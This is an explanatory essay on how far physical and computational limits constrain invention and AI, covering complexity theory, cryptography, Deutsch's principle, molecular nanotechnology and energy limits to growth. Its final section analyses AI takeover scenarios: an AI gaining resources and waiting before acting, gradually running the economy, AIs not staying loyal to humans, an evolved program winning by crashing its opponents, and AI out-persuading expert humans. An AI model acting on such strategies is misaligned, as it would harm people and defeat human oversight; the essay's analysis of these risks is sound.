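According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), an AI result from OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^2.25, and that no method can lower the exponent further. The previous best exponent was about 2.37.

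P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that researchers have seen VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the 1970s, and that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he writes in a December post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, that he sees no good approach and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime.

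Knowing whether P = NP would not settle what AI can do. If P = NP but the fastest method for 3-SAT took n^1000 steps, it would be too slow to use. If P ≠ NP, no fast method could solve every case of an NP-hard problem, but the cases an agent encounters might still be easy. P ≠ NP would not even guarantee that encryption is secure, because encryption depends on typical cases being hard.

### How far to trust an unproved barrier

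Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, wrote down his reasons for believing the three failed assumptions two years before they turned out to be false. He published them unchanged on the blog in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His only reasons for each were that many people had looked for a faster method without success and that he thought none existed. For P ≠ NP he had a further reason: a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for everything in NP. That makes P ≠ NP a safer assumption than the other three, though it doesn't prove it. One of Gasarch's favourite assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on approximate answers to many problems, turned out to be true.

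The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so a problem may have stayed unsolved for a long time even though few people were working on it. Hundreds of papers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but most of them derived its consequences and were not attempts to refute it.

The successes of 2026 may also give too gloomy a picture. In The Decoder, the mathematician Thomas Bloom estimates that only a small proportion of open problems can be solved with just existing theory, patience and belief. AI companies try many problems and announce the ones they solve, so their results are a biased sample, like the collections of experts' mistakes.

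The size of the improvement also matters. The 3SUM assumption failed by less than a thousandth in the exponent, which refuted the theory built on it but would hardly have mattered to anyone who needed 3SUM to be slow. HAWK lost half its effective key length, which was enough to end its candidacy. A large safety margin can protect a system against a moderately better attack, but not against a fast one like the attack on SIKE, another candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, which researchers broke in an hour on a laptop.

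Green thinks ciphers like AES are likely to hold up well because their designers deliberately made them messy and hard to untangle. He is less confident in public-key systems, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. These systems rely on mathematical problems with a neat structure and a hidden shortcut for the key's owner. Only a handful of suitable problems are known, and he thinks too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

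Attackers often don't need to solve the hard problem. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has read protected data without breaking the mathematics, such as tapping cables, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software. Before it attacked HAWK, Claude Mythos Preview had found programming errors in several widely used cryptographic libraries. A proof that no fast method can break a cipher would not protect a message from someone who reads it before its owner encrypts it.

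## How much room for invention the laws of physics leave

The laws of physics forbid some inventions, but they may permit far more than people have made. David Deutsch, a physicist at the University of Oxford and a founder of the theory of quantum computing, holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, as long as they have the right knowledge.

### Deutsch's principle

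An online note, *All Problems Are Solvable*, transcribes his reasoning from a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that nobody could bring about a certain change in the world, even with complete knowledge.
2. The absence of that change would then be a regularity of nature, since it would hold whatever anyone knew or tried.
3. The laws of nature explain regularities of that kind.
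4. So the laws of nature forbid the change.

Every change is therefore either forbidden or achievable, which Deutsch calls a "momentous dichotomy". *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, which quotes the phrase, admits that the principle sounds like the tautology that if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. The essay defends the principle by pointing out that Deutsch denies there is any barrier apart from physics. Deutsch also told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that only the laws of physics can permanently stop people from creating knowledge. This claim is more than a tautology because it rules out any physically possible invention that human minds could never understand.

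In an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch added that no way of creating knowledge is more powerful than the human one. If so, a superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but it could invent only what people could eventually invent too. The speed could still matter a great deal, since a machine might need ten years for something that would take people ten thousand.

Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, proposed rebuilding physics around the same dichotomy. Physicists usually predict what will happen from starting conditions and laws of motion. Constructor theory would instead state which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why. According to *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), ordinary physical theories have no natural place for such statements about what could happen, whether or not it ever does. A constructor is anything that causes a transformation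 and remains able to cause it again, as a catalyst or a factory does. In *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014), Deutsch and Chiara Marletto describe each task by its inputs and outputs, leaving out the constructor.

An inventor needs a way to make the first constructor, and some arrangements of matter that the laws of physics permit may be impossible to reach. The laws would allow a universe exactly like ours but with one extra electron. No known process could turn our universe into that one, because all known processes conserve total electric charge. This example is consistent with Deutsch's principle, which concerns transformations rather than arrangements, because conservation of charge forbids the transformation.

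Very heavy atomic nuclei are a less clear case. Theorists expect nuclei with about 114 protons and 184 neutrons to last much longer than nuclei with slightly different numbers. Physicists make such heavy elements by smashing two lighter nuclei together, but no pair they can use contains enough neutrons, and the nuclei of element 114 they have made have only about 175. No known law forbids a nucleus with 184. Someone may find another way to make one, or every way may require intermediate nuclei that decay too quickly.

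Step 3 of Deutsch's argument also leaves out facts about location and supplies. Because space is expanding, nothing sent from Earth today can ever reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light-years away. The laws of nature permit a bridge on a planet there, and somebody living there could build it, but nobody here can. So some things are neither forbidden nor achievable for us, unless Deutsch counts our location among the laws of nature. His dichotomy would then be as safe and uninformative as the general claim.

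The right knowledge may also have gone for good, as with the text of the burnt book.

### Permitted, buildable and buildable soon

An invention is permitted if it is physically possible. It is buildable if some sequence of steps leads to it from the tools, materials and energy that exist now. It is buildable soon if a particular group of people or machines could finish those steps within a stated time, such as ten years. Where Deutsch's principle holds, every permitted invention is also buildable, but the principle doesn't imply that any of them is buildable soon.

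The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for the state in which a civilisation is close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. He has conjectured that a civilisation will obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless its research effectively stops, for example because it dies out or gives up. The conjecture gives no timescale, so a civilisation could be certain of reaching maturity and still not know whether a given machine is 20 years away or 20,000.

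Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the technologies in their closing story speculative, but they think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would end up near the physical limits than to predict which machines it would use. That seems right if the AI has enough time, but it helps little in predicting the first few years, when the AI would have to work with the laboratories and factories people had already built.

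### What living things show

Living things offer one way to estimate how much room physics leaves for invention, because what they can do is a minimum for what is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares cite algae that run on sunlight and copy themselves, yet are only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. Each one contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by reading a strand of genetic instructions three letters at a time and adding the matching amino acid to a growing chain. In bacteria, a ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second. Different instructions produce different proteins, some of which make bone or wood.

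*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues on its website that what evolution has produced may fall far short of what physics allows. Natural selection is slow. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that raises reproduction by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread to everyone, or some 19,000 years for humans, and it has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. Selection also has trouble with changes that are useful only together. If five genes are each present in a tenth of the population and help only in combination, just one individual in 100,000 has all five. One result of these limits is the nerve that runs from a giraffe's brain to its larynx, which takes a detour of about 4.6 metres, down the neck, around the main artery of the heart and back up. In the fish from which giraffes descend, the same route was a straight line.

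Evolution also had to work with soft materials. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between the carbon atoms in diamond. That softness made proteins easier to evolve, because a small mutation often leaves a protein that still works. Engineers don't need their designs to survive random mutations, so they can use stronger materials. Aeroplanes carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as those the strongest birds can carry, and they carry them more than ten times as fast.

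How much technology could improve on biology varies from task to task. Cells make their chemical fuel with a rotating molecular motor called ATP synthase, which wastes so little energy that nobody could improve its efficiency by much. An organism also proves only that its own combination of abilities is possible. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, a 2026 study of how fast an automated economy could grow, points out that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances. Algae therefore prove that self-copying solar factories are possible, but not that anyone could run a city on them.

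### Calculating what nobody can build yet

Engineers can also estimate headroom by working out what a design would do before anyone has the tools to make it. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, named this exploratory engineering. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation is

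Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the speed a rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to air and gravity. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. Gunpowder manages about one kilometre per second, and the ratio rises to about 12,000.

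The result for hydrogen has held up, since hydrogen-fueled rockets fly regularly. The result for gunpowder also stands, but extending it to all solid fuels would have been a mistake. Chemists later made much better solid fuels, and rockets that burn only those have reached orbit. Showing that no design can work is harder than showing that one can, because the calculation has to cover every design.

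Epoch AI concedes that it chose its successes to make a point, and that the record might look much worse if anyone could list the failures. Collections of experts' mistakes have a similar bias, except that here people remember the successes.

### Feynman's speck of dust

In a 1959 lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated how small a space could hold the contents of all the world's books. He put the contents at about 10^15 bits and allowed 100 atoms per bit, for a total of 10^17 atoms. A solid cube of that many atoms is about a two-hundredth of an inch (0.13 millimetres) wide, barely large enough to see. Feynman knew that 100 atoms per bit was enough because DNA uses only about 50.

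Yudkowsky and Soares compare Feynman's estimate with a two-terabyte microSD card, which holds 17.6 trillion bits, about a fifty-seventh of Feynman's library. They say the card's storage element is 0.6 millimetres wide and conclude that engineers have come within a factor of a thousand of his estimate. But an element that wide has about 100 times the volume of Feynman's cube, so by their own figures the gap in storage density is about 6,000-fold.

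Even that estimate overstates how densely the card stores data. The densest flash memory of the mid-2020s holds roughly 25 billion bits per square millimetre of chip, in a stack of layers about a hundredth of a millimetre thick. At that density the card's data fill about seven cubic millimetres, and the gap is about 200,000-fold. Memory therefore still has a great deal of room to improve after more than 60 years of rapid progress.

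DNA comes much closer. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored computer files in synthetic DNA at a density of 215 million gigabytes per gram. At that density, Feynman's library would weigh about 0.6 milligrams and fill a cube 0.7 millimetres wide. So a library the size of a grain of sand can be built, and the laws of physics very probably allow one the size of a dust speck. But writing and reading DNA takes hours or days, and Feynman's estimate left out the machinery for finding a page.

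### Freitas's artificial blood cell

In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed, on paper, an artificial red blood cell: a diamond or sapphire sphere a thousandth of a millimetre wide, filled with compressed gas. He calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and proposed filling it to only 1,000. He estimated that the spheres would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, and that a person with enough of them could go without breathing for about four hours.

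A rough check supports the figure. A natural red cell holds about 280 million molecules of haemoglobin, and each can carry four molecules of oxygen. In a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres, that makes 12 million oxygen molecules per cubic micrometre. For a gas at pressure P and temperature T, the simplest formula gives a density of

P/kT ≈ 2.4 × 10^10

molecules per cubic micrometre at 1,000 atmospheres and body temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant. That is about 1,900 times the density in a red cell. Freitas's 236 is lower because real oxygen takes up more room at such pressures, and because the oxygen has to share the sphere with a tank for carbon dioxide, pumps, a power supply that burns glucose, and a simple computer.

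The arithmetic shows that strong materials could store far more oxygen than haemoglobin does, but not that the pumps would work or that a body would tolerate trillions of tiny diamonds. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might fail, but answer that engineers need only one success in a thousand attempts. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls better artificial blood physically impossible, but it assumes that at least one of the thousand designs can be built.

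Manufacturing is the main obstacle. Freitas's device contains about 18 billion atoms in exact positions. A machine that placed one atom per second would need 570 years to make a single device, so a useful dose would require huge numbers of machines that worked much faster.

### Drexler's molecular factories

Drexler proposed such machines in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In Drexler's alternative, called mechanosynthesis, a tiny arm would hold a reactive molecule, press it against a chosen spot on a workpiece until a bond formed, and withdraw. Many arms working in parallel could build parts, which larger machines would assemble into products. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a possible result, a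 desktop device that would take in electricity and simple gases such as propane and make large diamond-like objects, possibly including other nanofactories, with every atom in its intended place.

Drexler chose stiff materials because heat makes every small object shake. A tip of stiffness s wanders from its target by a typical distance of

x = √(kT/s).

At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tip would nearly always hit the atom it was aimed at. A tip a hundred times softer would wander by 0.2 nanometres and often hit the wrong one.

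Drexler tried to keep his designs conservative. He designed computers out of sliding diamond rods, for example, because he could analyse rods more easily than electronics. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a less conservative design that would give off about 10,000 times less heat per operation. *Nanosystems* also sketched a robot arm with millions of atoms, and a later designer needed only 2,596. These later designs suggest that Drexler did not overstate what the machines could do if they existed, but they don't show whether anyone can build them.

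### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. He first objected that a single assembler would be too slow. In a 2001 article he calculated that, at a billion atoms a second, it would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of a product. Assemblers that copied themselves would solve that problem, because after 50 doublings there would be about 10^15 of them, enough to make the same amount in about half a second.

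His other two objections were about chemistry. He argued that during a reaction, an assembler would have to control the atom it was placing and perhaps a dozen atoms around it. The fingers needed to hold them all would themselves be made of atoms and would not fit into the space. He called this the problem of fat fingers. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom reactive enough to bond to the workpiece might stay bonded to the fingers.

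Drexler replied in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange in 2003. He said that his assemblers had no such fingers and didn't need them. The assemblers would hold whole molecules rather than separate atoms, and position them so that the desired reaction was much more likely than any other. He pointed out that ribosomes and enzymes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

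Smalley then changed his argument. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Grey goo is unlikely*, he wrote that controlling the atoms would take "something very much like an enzyme". He thought enzymes need water, and that a factory running on water-based chemistry could never make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his proposed machines were dry and resembled conveyor belts rather than cells. Smalley replied that Drexler was living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

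Ribosomes show that a programmable machine can assemble molecules precisely. Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water, since chemists had known since the 1980s that many enzymes work in organic solvents with almost none. But a ribosome makes soft chains in a warm liquid, so it does not prove that a dry machine can make diamond. Drexler relied on calculation for that claim. Smalley never showed that any law of physics forbids such a machine, but he was right to ask which reactions, with which tools, would add each atom.

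### What laboratories have achieved

Experimenters have done simple versions of what Drexler described. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell University used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a single iron atom. In 2003 a team in Osaka pulled one silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place by mechanical force alone.

Progress towards a molecular factory has been poor. titotal, the physicist who criticised the story of the falling apple, reviewed the field in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s with a four-stage plan: show that mechanosynthesis with diamond works, use it to build complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and then build a nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories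 by 2030. titotal found that every paper on their publication list was theoretical or computational. The papers looked sound, and Freitas and Merkle never got the funding they wanted, so the missed dates are weak evidence that the goal is impossible, but much better evidence against the view that molecular factories are nearly ready. One reader replied that at least two private companies were still pursuing the idea.

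Other laboratories can now position atoms precisely for narrower purposes. In 2025 a team at Silicon Quantum Computing in Sydney described an 11-qubit quantum processor made of phosphorus atoms in silicon. The team used a microscope tip to clear places for the atoms on a silicon surface. The method makes small patterns on one surface at a time, and nobody could use it to make material by the kilogram.

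Proteins offer another route, which Drexler had also suggested. Engineers would design proteins that hold and move other molecules, use them to make tools from slightly harder materials, and repeat the process with those tools. AI has made the first step much easier. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025), Anna Lauko, Samuel Pellock and colleagues at the University of Washington used AI to design enzymes that carry out a reaction with several stages, and the enzymes' actual shapes closely matched the designs. Other researchers used similar tools that year to design proteins that protected mice from snake toxins. But custom proteins are soft and each does one job, so many unproven steps remain between them and a machine that builds in diamond. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* still classed atomically precise manufacturing as speculative in 2026 and left it out of its calculations.

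### How much AI could speed it up

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could develop molecular factories, because they see the problem as mainly one of thinking and don't expect the testing to take long. Epoch AI quotes a similar forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a population of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology or something comparable within a year or two. Several readers of titotal's review objected that the slow progress of a few underfunded people is weak evidence of what an AI could do. titotal answered that an AI would face the same physical difficulties as they do.

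Both sides have a point. An AI could put far more effort into the theory than the field has ever received. An accurate simulation of a single reaction can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, but an AI could run thousands of them. However, nobody knows how many rounds of experiments it would take to get from the first diamond bond to a working tool.

Epoch AI argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AIs will become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It recommends choosing one technology, specifying how many AIs are working on it and what equipment they have, and then estimating how long they would need. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build it in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. Until somebody makes such an estimate for molecular manufacturing, it looks likely that physics permits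 it and plausible that it can be built, but whether it could be built soon is a guess.

One reader of titotal's review wondered why anyone would make tiny self-copying machines before large ones. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* examines a large one, a solar power system made by robots. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, so new smelting methods could cut their energy use by about half at most.

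Solar panels have much more room for improvement, because today's panels contain a lot of material to make them last for decades. The study designs a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year. Even with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to make it, compared with about a year for present-day panels. Once delays and the energy needed to build the factories are included, the power supply could double every two weeks or so. Nanotechnology would not do much better unless it used its energy on the spot, since its batteries and cables would be subject to the same physics.

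This design needs abundant robot labour and a kind of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet mass-produce. Robots and computer chips also have longer supply chains than plastic film, so the rest of the economy might grow more slowly. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AIs will first direct human workers, because this requires no new machines.

### Sunlight and economic growth

Sunlight gives a rough idea of how much energy use could grow on Earth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that people use energy at about 0.01% of the rate at which sunlight reaches the planet. Other figures in the paper imply about 0.1%, but the lower percentage is better, because people use about 1.9 × 10^13 watts and about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight arrive at the top of the atmosphere. Existing solar panels intercept only about 1.2 × 10^12 watts of it, according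 to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, and turn a fifth of that into electricity.

Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI that can do most human work could cause explosive growth, which they define as world output at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. If each unit of output keeps needing the same amount of energy, the economy could grow about 10,000-fold before it used as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If land use has to grow in proportion to output, there is room for about 67-fold growth, because towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu round this to a hundredfold.

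| Growth per year | Years to grow 100-fold | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, about the present rate | 156 | 312 |
| 10% | 48 | 97 |
| 30% | 18 | 35 |
| 100% | 7 | 13 |

Physical limits therefore leave room for explosive growth to begin, but they would end it within decades on Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu think these limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century. If AI can do nearly all human work, they put the chance of such growth at only about 50%, because regulation or shortages of other inputs might hold it back. By April 2025, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, they had become convinced that explosive growth would come, though not before about 2045. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts growth rates far below theirs, but also predicts that AI will transform the world.

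The 10,000-fold figure is an upper bound for solar power on the Earth, because clouds reflect some of the light and no panel captures all the rest. Forethought allows for a 3,000-fold increase. Nuclear power would not add much, because it releases heat that would not otherwise be there. If reactors supplied a hundred times as much energy as people use today, they would release about 3.7 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the same extra heating as from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. More efficient technology could postpone the limit by producing more from each joule. Collectors in space could capture about a billion times more energy than Forethought's limit for the Earth, enough for another 79 years of growth at 30% a year.

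## Whether the limits would stop an AI from overpowering humanity

Step 4 of the argument claims that AI catastrophe scenarios require physically or logically impossible feats. Whether this is true depends on how capable an AI would need to be to overpower people, and that level may be far below what physics allows.

### Ceilings and opponents

Physical limits could stop an AI from overpowering humanity only if human abilities were already close to those limits, because a contest depends on how much better one side is than the other. A cheetah runs at about 30 metres per second, a ten-millionth of the speed of light, and still catches gazelles because they are slower.

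AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017, did not play perfectly. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* counts 24 losses in 1,200 games against Stockfish, the leading program of the time. The essay puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500, compared with 2500 for a grandmaster. By the standard formula, the grandmaster can expect to score

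1 / (1 + 10^((3500 − 2500)/400)) ≈ 0.3%

of the points. AlphaZero's distance from perfect play is no help to a human opponent.

People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. There are only 255,168 possible games, and two players who make no mistakes always draw, so a superintelligence playing by the rules could not beat a careful ten-year-old.

In the real world, players can also make moves outside the game, such as distracting the child, offering sweets in return for a win, or altering the board while nobody is looking. Even a simple program won this way in a 1997 contest at the University of Texas, where students' programs played a five-in-a-row version on an unlimited board. The program, which had evolved by trial and error, placed its marks so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed.

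Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich", relative to a particular mind, if it has too many possible strategies for that mind to search and the known rules give no easy way to prove that an outcome is impossible. For an adult, tic-tac-toe is not rich if it consists only of moves on nine squares, but it becomes rich when two people play it in a room, because nobody can list everything one player might say or do to the other.

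Real situations resemble the closed game when the defenders can list all the other side's possible actions and the other side can't influence whoever enforces the rules. A computer without power can do nothing, however intelligent the program stored on it. The situation is also fairly close to the closed game when an AI can give only 20 yes-or-no answers to questions about mathematics, since 20 bits are too few for a persuasive essay. The AI could still give a wrong answer that its users act on. If the users connect it to the internet and let it write code, spend money and talk to the public, they can no longer list everything it might do.

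### Familiar inventions

*To what extent can humans forecast* suggests that physics makes even a superintelligence fairly predictable. An AI would have to get its energy from known sources such as sunlight, wind or atomic nuclei, and move it through something like today's grids and pipelines. On this view, its inventions would probably look familiar, even if they worked better than ours.

Physical limits clearly restrict how much a superintelligence could improve some machines. A heat engine that takes in heat at 1,600 °C and releases it at 25 °C can turn at most 84% of that heat into work. The best gas power stations already convert over 60%, so at the same temperatures a superintelligence could get at most about 40% more work from the same heat.

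An army can know roughly how its opponent's weapons work and still lose badly to them. At the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery lost about 50 men and killed around 12,000. Many of its opponents had rifles of their own.

### The missing queen

The same essay makes a stronger argument that a lack of resources can outweigh greater skill. It values a pawn at about 200 rating points, so AlphaZero without its queen would drop to a rating of around 1500, and a grandmaster should beat it easily. An AI in conflict with humanity would likewise start without an army, factories or mines.

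Later chess games have partly tested this estimate. Programmers trained a version of another program, Leela, to play without its queen, and it has beaten masters in fast games. Skill can make up for more missing material than the essay's conversion implies, at least when the human has little time to think.

In open battle, numbers may matter even more than in chess. In a simple model that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters. To match 100,000 soldiers, an AI with 1,000 robots would need each robot to be 10,000 times as effective as a soldier. So an AI cleverer than any general could still lose a war it started too early.

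Starting with few resources would handicap an AI, much as starting without a queen handicaps a chess player. But the AI could gain resources before any conflict, because companies and governments give useful systems money, computers and access to machinery. It could also wait before acting. The handicap is a good reason to doubt that an AI could win soon after someone switched it on, but a weaker reason for confidence once people have handed over much of their economy.

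*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), the longer work that the chess essay comes from, divides catastrophe scenarios into two groups. In one, an AI performs a single exceptional feat, such as designing a virus or tiny robots that kill everyone. In the other, AIs do huge numbers of tasks that people can already do, until they run so much of the world that people lose control of it.

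Physical impossibility could rule out only the first group. People already drive lorries, run power stations and command armies, so these tasks don't violate any law of physics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of AI doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 at 0.4%. They multiply ten probabilities, including those of having cheap robots, having enough chips and avoiding a major war. Most of the obstacles they consider concern cost, time and politics, which could delay such a takeover without making it impossible.

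### Whether intelligence stops near the human level

If no mind could be much more intelligent than a person, no AI could gain a large advantage by thinking better. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, suspects this might be true. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he points out that physical quantities such as temperature and speed have limits, and infers that reason has one too. He then asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at that limit.

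The comparison with speed weakens his argument. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's newsletter, observed that machines can be slower than light and still very fast by human standards. An airliner flies about 20 times as fast as the best sprinter runs, at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

Hoel offers a more technical reason to expect limits, based on the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s. According to these theorems, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, if all strings of 0s and 1s are equally likely, no method can guess the next bit correctly more than half the time. Hoel concludes more broadly that a mind that improves at some tasks must get worse at others, so specialists will always outcompete a generalist.

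The theorems are correct, but they give worlds with no pattern the same weight as worlds like ours. The actual world has patterns, such as the Sun rising each day and people wanting money, so some methods do better than others at nearly everything that matters. For example, humans outperform lizards at a huge variety of problems. Hoel acknowledges that the theorems depend on their assumptions, and in a later note he accepts that single AI systems have become good at many tasks.

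The blogger Kaura answers both writers in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura grants that no mind can solve every problem, but argues that to overpower humanity, an AI would only have to be better than people at predicting and influencing the world. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive drying and freezing, are much hardier than humans, but people can still clear them from a square kilometre if they want to.

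Kaura traces many of the limits on human thought to biology. Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, and neurons much smaller than those in the cortex would misfire at random. Evolution shaped the brain for getting along in groups, which sometimes rewards being likeable more than being right. Engineers who build an AI don't face these restrictions. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which counts against Hoel's view that mental abilities trade off against each other.

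These points make it unlikely that the ceiling is exactly at the human level, but they don't show how much power an AI would gain from greater intelligence, which Kaura leaves open. An AI might also face other AIs. Hoel expects specialised systems to beat a general one, and a reader of Kaura's essay expects AIs that cooperate to outnumber and restrain any that go wrong. Kaura doubts that people would know which specialised systems to build, or that the cooperating AIs would stay loyal to humans. If the reader is right, an AI would also need an advantage over the world's other AIs, which would be much harder to gain.

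### Planning around a god

Arguments about limits often target the idea of an all-powerful AI. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes becoming preoccupied with a machine that would arrive suddenly and hold complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put the probability of this scenario well below 50%, but he found it hard to think about anything else. He thought less about slow progress, or about several countries gaining advanced AI at the same time, until his research made him work through those cases in detail.

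Wulfsohn still considers the god scenario a real possibility and wants people to prepare for it, but he worries that a preoccupation with it distorts decisions and alienates the public and politicians. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related complaint about chief executives who assume superintelligence could overcome every obstacle. They add that some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption.

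The god scenario can also mislead sceptics, because refuting it leaves Wulfsohn's other scenarios untouched.

### A prediction about two skills

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that there are few real tasks at which AI could far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many others, including forecasting and persuasion, they think chance makes some error unavoidable and people already perform about as well as possible.

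Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest", but not about, for example, changing someone's opinion about a tax. People often leave out these qualifications, which makes the prediction easier to refute.

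### Testing persuasion

The largest test so far comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

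| Who did the persuading | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, slowed to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI at full speed | About 13 to 14 |

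The expert debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote messages of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. This result fits the idea that there is a low limit on how much anyone can persuade with a given number of words. But people can't write five times as much in less than a second, so the limit for a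 machine is higher than theirs.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and many people are glad to give a few pence to children. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes the essay's empirical predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. That was premature for persuading people to act against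 their self-interest, since nobody has yet shown that an AI is better than a skilled con artist at getting people to give up their savings.

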